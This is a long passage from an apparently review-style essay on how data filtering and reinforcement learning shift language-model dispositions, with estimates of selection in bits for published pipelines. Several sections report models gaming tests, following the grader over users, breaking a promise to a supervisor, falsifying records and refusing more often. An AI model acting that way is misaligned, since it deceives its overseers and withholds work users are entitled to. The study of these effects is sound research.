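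In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) added data that distinguished between two motives: following a charter of fair rules and maximising profit. They trained models that assigned trading ships on 190 million tokens of documents in favour of one motive or the other, then gave them 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

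Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Each example was a choice among five ships, so the replacements carried at most about 380 bits. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation as often as before. With reinforcement learning in place of examples, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points, even though the reward didn't distinguish between the motives. Starting frequencies therefore don't reliably decide the outcome, even when the reward favours neither motive.

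### The case for keeping some bad data

Developers can label bad text instead of removing it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models to predict text given a score from a reward model, so that users could later ask for high-scoring text. This cut undesirable outputs by up to a factor of ten and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares five methods and finds labelling generally the best, although filtering did better on a programming test.

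Bad data can also make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of clean text, plus between 0% and 25% text from the abusive forum 4chan. More 4chan text made the model more toxic before any correction, but also better at recognising toxic text. They then steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity as they generated text. With weak steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained on none, though too much of it made the result worse again.

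Their explanation is that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so attempts to suppress it also damage those concepts. One of Tice and colleagues' results fits this account. After further training, the model with added misaligned examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, although it had started out worse. Starting frequency is therefore an incomplete measure of how hard a behaviour is to select against, because a model that shows it more often may also represent it more clearly.

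*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It varied the share of bad examples in the pretraining of small models on artificial tasks, then trained the models to misbehave on one task. When that task was hard, the misbehaviour spread more widely in models that had seen more bad examples, but the share made little difference when the task was easy.

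The best time to introduce safe data may also depend on how developers use the model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, started their interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models under ordinary text generation, but starting at 0% worked better when the developer also steered the model towards safe outputs during generation.

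Whether to keep bad data may depend on whether the target is knowledge or behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford suggest a reason. Their model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, probably because it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so a model that has never seen them used abusively lacks that cue. The method of filtering also mattered, since the model trained without whole medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

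## Experiments on which dispositions survive filtering or reward

A founder leaves pretraining with some dispositions already in place, and later rounds of filtering or reward may strengthen them, weaken them or leave them alone. A filter's bits describe the outputs it keeps. To compare them with a change in disposition, we can ask how much selection would have produced the same change directly. If the share of answers that show a behaviour goes from a to b, the smallest shift that selection among those answers could have used is

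b · log(b/a) + (1−b) · log[(1−b)/(1−a)]

For example, raising a behaviour from 10% to 50% takes at least 0.74 bits of selection. In some experiments, a disposition moved further than this although the filter selected for something else, or even against the disposition.

### Preferences that pass through filtered numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through text unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the same three stages. The teacher is a model given a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You love cats." It continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes every visible reference to the animal. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, then trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples and answers 50 open questions about its preferences.

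The effect can be large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. The student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named owls 9% of the time when their teacher loved owls and 0% when it hated them. For the colour crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%.

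Raising the share of crimson answers from 3% to 65% by selecting among answers about colours would take at least 2.4 bits, or about 35 draws per question with a perfect scorer. The filter in these experiments did not select for the preference, and any effect it had should have weakened the preference. If the filter discarded a tenth of the sequences, for example, it applied 0.15 bits per sequence.

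The preference comes from the source of the data. For any output y that the filter keeps,

log[ p_kept(y) / p_student(y) ] = log[ p_kept(y) / p_teacher(y) ] + log[ p_teacher(y) / p_student(y) ]

The first term on the right is the logarithm of the filter's selection weight. The second is the difference between teacher and student, which exists before any filtering. The filter's bits measure only the first term, but the student trains on the sum of both. The second term can be too small to notice in any one sequence and still matter in total. At 0.001 bits per sequence, a million sequences provide 1,000 bits of evidence that the teacher wrote them.

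Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some evidence of the teacher's preference in how often each number appears, which a filter for words about animals can't detect. They replaced every number in a set of sequences with a random draw that matched the teacher's frequencies, so the order of the numbers and their relation to the prompt carried no information. Small Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. In earlier studies of chat models, similar replacements removed most of the effect.

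### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same parameters. A simple version shows how it works. Suppose the teacher moves from the shared parameters by a small step ε·Δ, which makes it like owls. Its outputs on some prompt then change by about ε·J·Δ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each parameter on each output. If the student takes a step of size α to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by

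α·ε·JᵀJ·Δ

The dot product of the student's step and the teacher's step Δ is α·ε·|J·Δ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about. If Δ was a training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, a small enough step by the student also increases the student's preference for owls, unless the dot product is zero.

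The theorem covers one small training step by a student that imitates the teacher's full output probabilities, whereas real students take many steps on sampled text. It also assumes that the student and teacher start from the same parameters. If they don't, the student's J differs from the teacher's, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign.

Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between different base models, and several later experiments had similar results. The Llama student in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* trained on the same million sequences as the Qwen student, but named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher skilled at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated requests. A student with the same base model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting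 after training on these answers, while a control trained on the original model's answers gained nothing. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

Tang and colleagues tested which part of the "same base model" matters. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, and measured how far each of these students' preference exceeded that of its matched control.

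| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Far more students were above every control than would be expected by chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point. But without one, the effect is typically small, even among the students that showed it most clearly.

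Transfer is strongest between models that share a base model, as models in a lineage usually do. In plain best-of-n, a model trains on its own filtered outputs, so teacher and student are identical at first and only the filter matters. They differ if the developer adds an instruction while generating the data, or restarts each round from the original base model. In the second case, the new model learns from a teacher that has changed over several rounds, and may pick up changes that nobody selected for.

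*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes came to prefer something similar to the teacher's favourite instead of the favourite itself. Their preferences shifted broadly early in training and more specifically later. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also compared students' internal representations of images, which moved towards the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 students. The size of the shift was similar whether the teacher loved the thing, hated it or merely thought about it, although the students' stated favourites differed greatly. A student's representations can therefore change without a corresponding change in behaviour.

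### Cheating that returns after every cheat is removed

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested a filter that could identify the unwanted behaviour perfectly. The researchers gave a model programming tasks with an instruction that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They removed every answer in which it cheated, deleted the instruction from the rest, and trained the model on them. After training, the model cheated more than before, although it had never trained on a successful cheat.

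The surviving answers had honest final programs, but the reasoning before them was often about the tests and how to cheat them. Training without the instruction taught the model to reason this way unprompted, and in new tasks that reasoning sometimes ended in cheating.

More selection against a behaviour can therefore go with a worse result. Suppose the instruction raises the model's rate of cheating from 10% of answers to 40%. A developer who uses the instruction and then removes the cheats applies 0.74 bits of selection, while a developer who removes them without having used the instruction applies 0.15. The first developer has selected about five times as strongly against cheating by this measure, but their data still carries the effects of the instruction. The bits measure distance from the instructed model, but the relevant baseline is the uninstructed model, because users will get the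 model without the instruction.

The comparison with the model before training shows that a perfect check on the final answer can miss what a model learns from that answer. It doesn't show that removing the cheats did any harm, and leaving them in would presumably have made the model worse still. A safety screen can fail in a similar way. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass such a screen and still make a model misaligned.

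### Traits carried by choices alone

In both of these experiments, the student learned from text that a different or differently instructed model had written. A trait can also pass to the student when the teacher only selects existing text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called Logit-Linear Selection, which scores examples in an existing preference dataset by how well they agree with a teacher prompted to have some trait. The method generates no new text, so any change in the student comes from the selection.

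Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, went further by training the student only on its own outputs. For each prompt, the student, a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote eight lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal, so any difference between the two runs had to come from the judges.

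By Kim and Choi's main criterion, the twins differed in the expected direction in 17 of 48 experimental settings after 80 training steps. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in the two settings where they tried it, so the order of the eight lists was enough to produce the effect there. When they removed the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed, the effect disappeared, although the students still changed as much as before in other ways.

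The explanation resembles the covariance in the Price equation. For each list, k measures how much more likely the list becomes when the student moves slightly towards preferring the first animal. The preference grows if the judge tends to give higher scores to lists with a high k. For example, judges gave higher scores to syllables that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the number lists they slightly favoured larger or smaller numbers. Judges based on a different model showed their preferences in other lists, where k was unrelated to the scores, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them.

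The typical effect was small, multiplying the odds between the two animals by about 1.07. For someone choosing evenly between them, this would raise the first animal's share from 50% to 51.7%, a shift of less than a thousandth of a bit. The ranking of eight lists can carry up to 15.3 bits, so the judge applied plenty of selection, but almost all of it favored features that both judges liked.

The student's answers changed in only two of the 12 settings where Kim and Choi sampled them, and these results were weak after correction for the number of tests. They repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, in 12 settings with 40 pairs of runs each. The student's preferences moved reliably in seven settings, sometimes away from the judge's preference, and its answers changed in four. Selection on meaningless text can therefore change a disposition that matters,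 but these experiments give no reason to expect large effects in a single run.

### Rewarding beneficial behaviour

When the scorer explicitly rewards a disposition, the disposition can shift much more. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, lists 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations to test these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for a good response to each conversation. In one, a user wants a cosmetic change to 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good response limits the change to a few idle robots and prepares a way to undo it.

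These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the other 95%. A baseline model was trained with the same compute on only the standard mixture. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained on these conversations scored 0.607 on average, and the baseline scored 0.406.

The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. It had statistically significant gains on 30 tests and significant losses on three. The average gain was 3.6 points on 16 tests that used data from real conversations with users.

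A stricter experiment limited the new data to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. Its score on a test of cheating in impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. If that score is the share of tasks on which the model behaved honestly, the rise corresponds to 0.31 bits of selection on those tasks, or roughly best-of-3 with a perfect scorer. The new rewards applied no selection to programming, so the rise came from generalisation.

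The choice of prompts can't explain the gains. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Each model learned from its own outputs, so the difference came from the scorer rather than from the source of the data, as it had in the number experiments.

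The trained model improved partly because it was more cautious. On the alignment tests, it refused 23.9% of requests in full or in part, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday conversation rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the trained model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused.

The effect may spread because many good behaviours depend on a few underlying tendencies. Across OpenAI's models, however, scores on different alignment tests rise and fall together only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.11. Many dispositions could therefore be separate, so a developer can't assume that training one will improve another.

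#### Persistence under pressure

A disposition should also last. Jagadeesh and colleagues first tried to undermine it with a prompt telling the models to give bad medical advice. On five health tests, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful advice helped both models equally, so the trained model's smaller drop wasn't just a result of it becoming less responsive to instructions.

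They then trained models to give bad medical advice. This kind of narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall for the model before reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
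| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the trained model's other behaviour worsened much less. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so this resistance might come from extensive reinforcement learning of any kind. Only a comparison with the standard baseline could test this, and the researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

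### Models that follow the grader

A model that scores well on alignment tests might be honest because it values honesty, or because it expects its grader to reward honesty. The two motives produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

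Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used training to change a model's beliefs about what its grader and its users prefer. Asking the model directly or stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would be inconclusive, because a capable model may recognise the test. They trained two copies of the model on about 9,000 invented documents each, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a program and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

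The documents must describe the preferences of both the grader and the user. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models generalized that preference to everyone else. When the two preferences conflict, a shift towards the grader's can't be an attempt to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct party every time. It also gave a higher reading for a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version.

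They then applied the method to several checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The model's choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the run had mainly increased its sensitivity to the grader.

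A final test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without using that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
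| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often with no documents as with documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty had a large effect, and the model became honest once it believed them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying records. If graders had always rewarded honesty during such tests, the late checkpoint might have looked like the more honest of the two checkpoints.

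Measuring the run's total selection in bits would not have revealed this change. Reward can favour reward-seeking only where reward-seeking produces better-scoring outputs than other motives do, and most of the selection in a long run may be for ordinary programming skill. The results apply only to the kinds of tasks in the tests, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that unnoticed differences between the sets of documents could have favoured one party.

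#### An attempt to reproduce the result

In December 2026, the LessWrong user vigji applied the method to Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's developers have released checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. vigji published the code, documents and test results, so other researchers can check whether the method or the model explains why the effect was absent.

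The two findings are compatible because Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training run, and reward-seeking may depend on how long a run lasts and how often its tasks reward attention to the grader. Reinforcement learning did change a related trait in the Olmo family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentions about twice as often that it may be taking a test. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, since noticing a test is different from acting to please the grader, but it makes it less likely that Olmo's reinforcement learning was too weak to affect such traits.

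### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Researchers want to predict which training runs will produce reward-seeking. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the separate training pressures behind a change, so researchers can test arguments they had previously made only in words. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments. An environment is a type of task together with its way of awarding reward.

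Alexander Meinke, who co-wrote the framework, had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a toy model in *Physics of RL*. In the model, a program can approach each task either by reasoning about what the grader wants or by using a skill local to that environment. An approach becomes more common if it earns more reward, and the program gets better at each approach with practice. Practice in one environment can also help in others, depending on how similar they are.

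A simplified example shows why variety matters. Suppose the program makes 1,000 attempts, reasons about the grader in 1% of them, and can use what it learns about graders in every environment, while each local skill works in only one.

| Number of environments | Practice at reasoning about the grader | Practice at each local skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 attempts | 990 attempts |
| 100 | 10 attempts | about 10 attempts |
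| 1,000 | 10 attempts | about 1 attempt |

With one environment, the local skill improves much faster and will probably win. With 100, the two approaches get equal practice, and with 1,000, reasoning about the grader is ahead. A strategy that starts ten times rarer would need ten times as many environments to catch up. In Meinke's simulations, the number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over likewise follows a nearly straight line on a log-log plot.

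This adds to Geodesic's result that a rare strategy takes longer to spread. Curation can make reward-seeking rare in the founder, but a sufficiently varied run could still make it dominant. Meinke assumes that reward-seeking gives better results on average at the start and carries over to new environments at least as well as local skills do. He also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a reward-seeker, which he considers unrealistic, and that every attempt falls cleanly into one of two types. He recommends testing these assumptions in small models built for the purpose.

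A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also carries over to many environments, though it isn't reward-seeking. The argument that variety favours reward-seeking applies to any widely useful strategy, and honesty could be one if every environment rewarded it. Jagadeesh and colleagues saw broad gains from rewarding beneficial traits across 12 domains, but gains of similar size from using health alone, so their results don't show that variety was the cause. Variety should favour reward-seeking over honesty mainly when some environments reward dishonest answers, because following the grader then earns reward in every environment, while honesty doesn't.

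### Whether few bits mean little change

If filtering applies only a few bits of selection and the next model copies the kept outputs exactly, its behavior on the filtered prompts will change little. Its behavior on other prompts may change more, because the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts.

Soubki and colleagues' first simulation had no shared parameters. It stored a separate probability for every action, so if no action showed a trait, no reward could strengthen or weaken that trait. By contrast, the animal preferences of Kim and Choi's student models changed even though the models never wrote about animals. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

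Measurements of a model's internal activity may help predict the direction of those changes. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied how the values of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model shifted during training on preferred and rejected answers. They compared the model's internal activity on the two kinds of answer and measured how strongly the difference pointed towards each value. This forecast used only the dataset and required no training, and its rank correlation with the actual changes was 0.74. This stage weakened safety-related values that an earlier stage had strengthened. A count of bits would have given the size of the shift on the training prompts but would not have revealed this side effect.

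Equal amounts of selection can also lead to quite different dispositions. In the toy project *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model grade its own answers from 0 to 9 and trained it on those grades. All 60 runs started from the same model, and within each of two grading set-ups they differed only in their random seeds. Yet some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one adopted the identity of a guardian angel, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. The grades weren't tied to any outside standard, so small chance differences could grow with every update.

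Filtering can also shift a model's outputs a lot without changing a disposition. A scorer can't separate two motives that produce equally good answers, as in Geodesic's model. If half of a model's answers come from a wish to help and half from a wish to please the grader, best-of-1,024 shifts the outputs by up to 8.56 bits, but the selected answers still come equally from both motives. Separating them would require prompts on which the motives lead to different answers, like the 164 examples that moved Baines and colleagues' model from favoring the charter to favoring profit.

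An average over all prompts can hide such examples. If one prompt in 1,000 separates the two motives, best-of-16 on 10,000 prompts applies up to 26,500 bits of selection, but at most 26.5 of those bits come from the ten prompts that separate them. If the scorer prefers the grader-pleasing answer on those ten, they push the model towards reward-seeking, and the other 9,990 don't directly oppose it.

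## How much selection published training pipelines apply

Developers rarely report selection in bits, but their technical reports often give enough figures to estimate it. The number of samples per prompt, the scorer and the share of outputs kept determine the average shift per output. Multiplying that shift by the number of outputs kept gives the total for the dataset, and the number of rounds shows how many times the developer repeated the process.

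### Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model. Meta applied best-of-n to the latest version, using a reward model to score the samples, and trained on the winners. The last versions also used reinforcement learning. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced samples, and the smaller ones trained on its winners. The paper plots scores for up to 100 samples, and best-of-100 would shift the answers by at most 5.2 bits.

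The reward model predicted human preferences only roughly. It agreed with raters on 63.2% of pairs of answers, and on 80.7% of the pairs where raters considered one answer significantly better. If scores and preferences follow normal distributions, 63.2% agreement means a correlation of about 0.4 with an individual rater's preferences. Best-of-16 would then improve answers by about 0.7 standard deviations by that rater's standards, instead of 1.77. The correlation with the average rater is probably higher, because raters disagree with each other.

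Repeated filtering also made the third version, which was trained only on samples from the second, worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt, again with a reward model as the scorer. That applies at most 2.0 to 3.5 bits of selection per prompt in each round. If all six of Meta's rounds had used the same prompts and scorer, and each model had copied the winners exactly, the last model would have been 18 to 28 bits per prompt from the founder. The real shift from filtering was probably much smaller, because Meta collected new human preferences in every round and the winners were only part of the training data.

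Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers didn't improve it and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the programs the model wrote and kept only dialogues that passed every check, which gave the model information it didn't already have.

Lambert recounts that DeepSeek started training its reasoning model R1 on heavily filtered outputs from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning. After more reinforcement learning, DeepSeek filtered the new model's outputs to build a dataset of about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems. If half of the sampled reasoning answers passed, the filter applied about 600,000 bits of selection in total, one for each answer kept. If a quarter passed, it applied about 1.2 million bits.

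DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models, and the Allen Institute for AI used R1's answers to chat and safety prompts to train Olmo 3. Selection by one developer can therefore affect other developers' models.

Filtering was only part of the selection. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's success rate on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, which takes at least 1.4 bits of selection on those problems. The training penalized KL divergence from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore used 26 reference models over 10,400 steps and didn't limit the total distance from the first.

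### Pass rates and the choice of prompts

When a developer keeps only answers that pass a check, the pass rate determines how much selection the check applies. A 50% pass rate applies 1 bit of selection and takes two samples per kept answer on average, while a 5% pass rate applies 4.3 bits and takes 20.

The same rule can apply different amounts of selection to different models. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trained two sizes of model to answer questions about the weather. To pass the filter, an answer had to earn full credit and use the required tool. The 4-billion-parameter model passed in 31.7% of attempts, which gives a shift of 1.66 bits, and the 27-billion-parameter model passed in 55.0%, which gives a shift of 0.86 bits.

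These are averages over many questions, and the average shift per question also depends on how many answers the developer keeps from easy and hard questions. Suppose a model passes 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. The overall pass rate is 50%, which would correspond to a shift of 1 bit. If the developer keeps every passing answer, 90% of them come from the easy questions, and the average shift within a question is only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from favouring easy questions. If the developer keeps one passing answer per question, the average shift is 1.74 bits. *Zephyrus-R1* kept at most two answers per question, which falls between these two approaches.

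In *Marathoner* (2026), the large model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 computer tasks in each of three software set-ups and succeeded in 40,820 cases. At one attempt per task and set-up, that is a success rate of 26%, or 1.96 bits of selection. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the successes. With so few attempts per task, much of the selection may have favoured easy tasks rather than better ways of doing them.

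Some developers choose prompts by how often the model solves them. For reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's developers removed prompts that the model solved in more than five of eight attempts. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps a prompt only if the model passes at least twice and fails at least twice in four or more attempts. With four attempts, every prompt kept has a measured pass rate of 50%, so training on the passing answers would apply about 1 bit of selection. With 16 attempts, it could apply from 0.2 to 3 bits. Four attempts are also a noisy test, since the filter keeps a prompt with a true pass rate of 50% only 37.5% of the time.

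A model can also score its own solutions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) generated eight solutions to each mathematics problem and, if at least half gave the same final answer, kept those solutions, which applies at most 1 bit of selection. If all eight agree, the filter applies no selection, even if the answer is wrong. The paper also dropped solutions of 8,000 tokens or fewer. Short solutions added little, and excluding the long ones made the model much worse at hard problems.

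Selection of the problems was much stronger than selection by the agreement filter. The developers kept about one problem for every 140,000 documents they searched, which is 17 bits of selection if each problem counts as one document. The choice of problems determined what the model practised, while the agreement filter affected how it answered.

Olmo 3's developers filtered programming answers with software tests. For one set of Python problems, they drew up to 16 answers per problem from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and kept 466,677 in total. The estimated shift is 1 bit for a problem where eight of 16 answers pass, and 4 bits where only one of 16 passes.

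A developer can also rank outputs and keep a fixed share. *Dockerless* (2026) tested this on 16,000 attempts at fixing software, using a scorer that doesn't run the programs. Keeping the top 4,000, or a quarter, applies 2 bits of selection. A model trained on those solved 60.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on 4,000 random attempts. A model trained on all 16,000 solved 58.8%, no better than before training.

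### Filters in sequence

Most pipelines use several filters. If an output must pass both A and B, the total shift is

log₂[1/P(A)] + log₂[1/P(B given A)]

The second probability is the share of A's survivors that also pass B. Suppose each filter alone would keep a quarter of the outputs. If the filters are independent, together they keep a sixteenth of the outputs and apply 4 bits of selection. If they always agree, B removes nothing more, and the total stays at 2 bits. If half of A's survivors pass B, the total is 3 bits. If the filters conflict, so that only a tenth of A's survivors pass B, the total rises to 5.3 bits. Adding the filters' separate figures can therefore overstate or understate the total.

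For Llama 3, Meta kept examples that were in the top quarter of reward-model scores or received the highest rating from a Llama model. An example had to pass only one of these tests, so the combined filter kept at least a quarter of the examples and applied at most 2 bits of selection. If the Llama test also kept a quarter, the total would be 1.2 bits if the tests were independent and 1 bit if no example passed both. Meta found that the two tests often gave different results, so the selection was probably well below the 2-bit limit.

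Meta applied a stricter filter to programming answers, keeping only those with perfect marks for both correctness and style. The model's test results fell, mainly because the filter removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) used three filters to check the structure of reasoning examples, the quality of their answers and the value of their reasoning. Together the filters kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 examples, or 58%, which is a combined shift of 0.80 bits. Calculating this shift doesn't require knowing how much the filters overlapped.

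The share kept is a less reliable measure of selection when one of the filters is best-of-n. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) reports figures for each step in preparing examples for 3D coding agents. The developers started with 13,312 attempts at 5,283 tasks. They removed 2,389 attempts that failed minimum standards for individual measures, then another 833 that fell below an overall minimum score or belonged to a task with fewer than two acceptable attempts. They then kept the better attempt for each of the 5,045 remaining tasks.

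The pipeline kept 5,045 of 13,312 attempts and applied at most 0.68 bits of selection. The first two steps applied 0.40 bits. The last step, best-of-2, applied at most 0.28 bits, even though it discarded half of the remaining attempts. A single threshold that kept the same fraction overall would have applied 1.40 bits. The average score rose from 0.670 to 0.747 after the first two steps and to 0.791 after the third.

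Adding the bits from each step works here because the thresholds were applied first, so all their survivors had the same selection weight. Adding fails if best-of-n comes first. Suppose a developer applies best-of-16 and then uses the same scorer to keep the top quarter of the winners for a prompt. The separate figures add up to 4.65 bits, but the actual shift is up to 5.8 bits, because the top quarter consists of winners that already had high weights.

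A second filter can select for a different trait from the first. *SlimSearcher* (2026) had a web-research model attempt each query four times, kept only queries with both correct and incorrect attempts, and then chose the correct attempt that used the fewest resources. If one attempt was correct, the estimated shift is 2 bits, all for correctness. If three were correct, it is about 0.4 bits for correctness and up to 0.6 for efficiency. The second filter therefore selects for efficiency mainly on easier queries.

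Filters can also change behavior that the final scorer doesn't measure. *CacheRL* (2026) used GPT-5 to score 1,527 examples of a model calling software tools and kept the 44% that scored at least 3 out of 5. An earlier filter had limited the examples to at most five tool calls each, and those kept averaged only 1.5. A model trained on the kept examples alone used tools 52% of the time, down from 83% before. Producing that drop by direct selection would take at least 0.37 bits. The earlier limit probably explains much of the drop, and mixing the original training data back in restored more varied tool use.

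### Estimates for the pipelines

The table gives the estimated shift per kept output and the total over all kept outputs. Where the number of outputs is unavailable, the total is for 100,000 outputs.

| Pipeline | Scorer | What the developers kept | Bits per kept output | Kept outputs | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, one round | Reward model | Best of 10 to 30 | 2.0–3.5 at most | Per 100,000 | 200,000–350,000 at most |
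| *DeepSeek-R1*, reasoning | Correctness | Passing answers | 1, if half pass | About 600,000 | 600,000, if half pass |
| Olmo 3, Python problems | Software tests | Passes among up to 16 | 0–4 | 466,677 | Up to 1.9 million |
| *ZGCM-1*, reasoning | Three quality filters | 58% | 0.80 | 1,307,175 | 1.04 million |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, agreement filter | Agreement among eight solutions | Majority answers | 1 at most | Per 100,000 | 100,000 at most |
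| *SlimSearcher* | Correctness, then efficiency | Best correct attempt of four | 1.0–2.0 | Per 100,000 | 100,000–200,000 |
| *Marathoner* | Task success | 26% | 1.96 | 40,820 | 80,000 |
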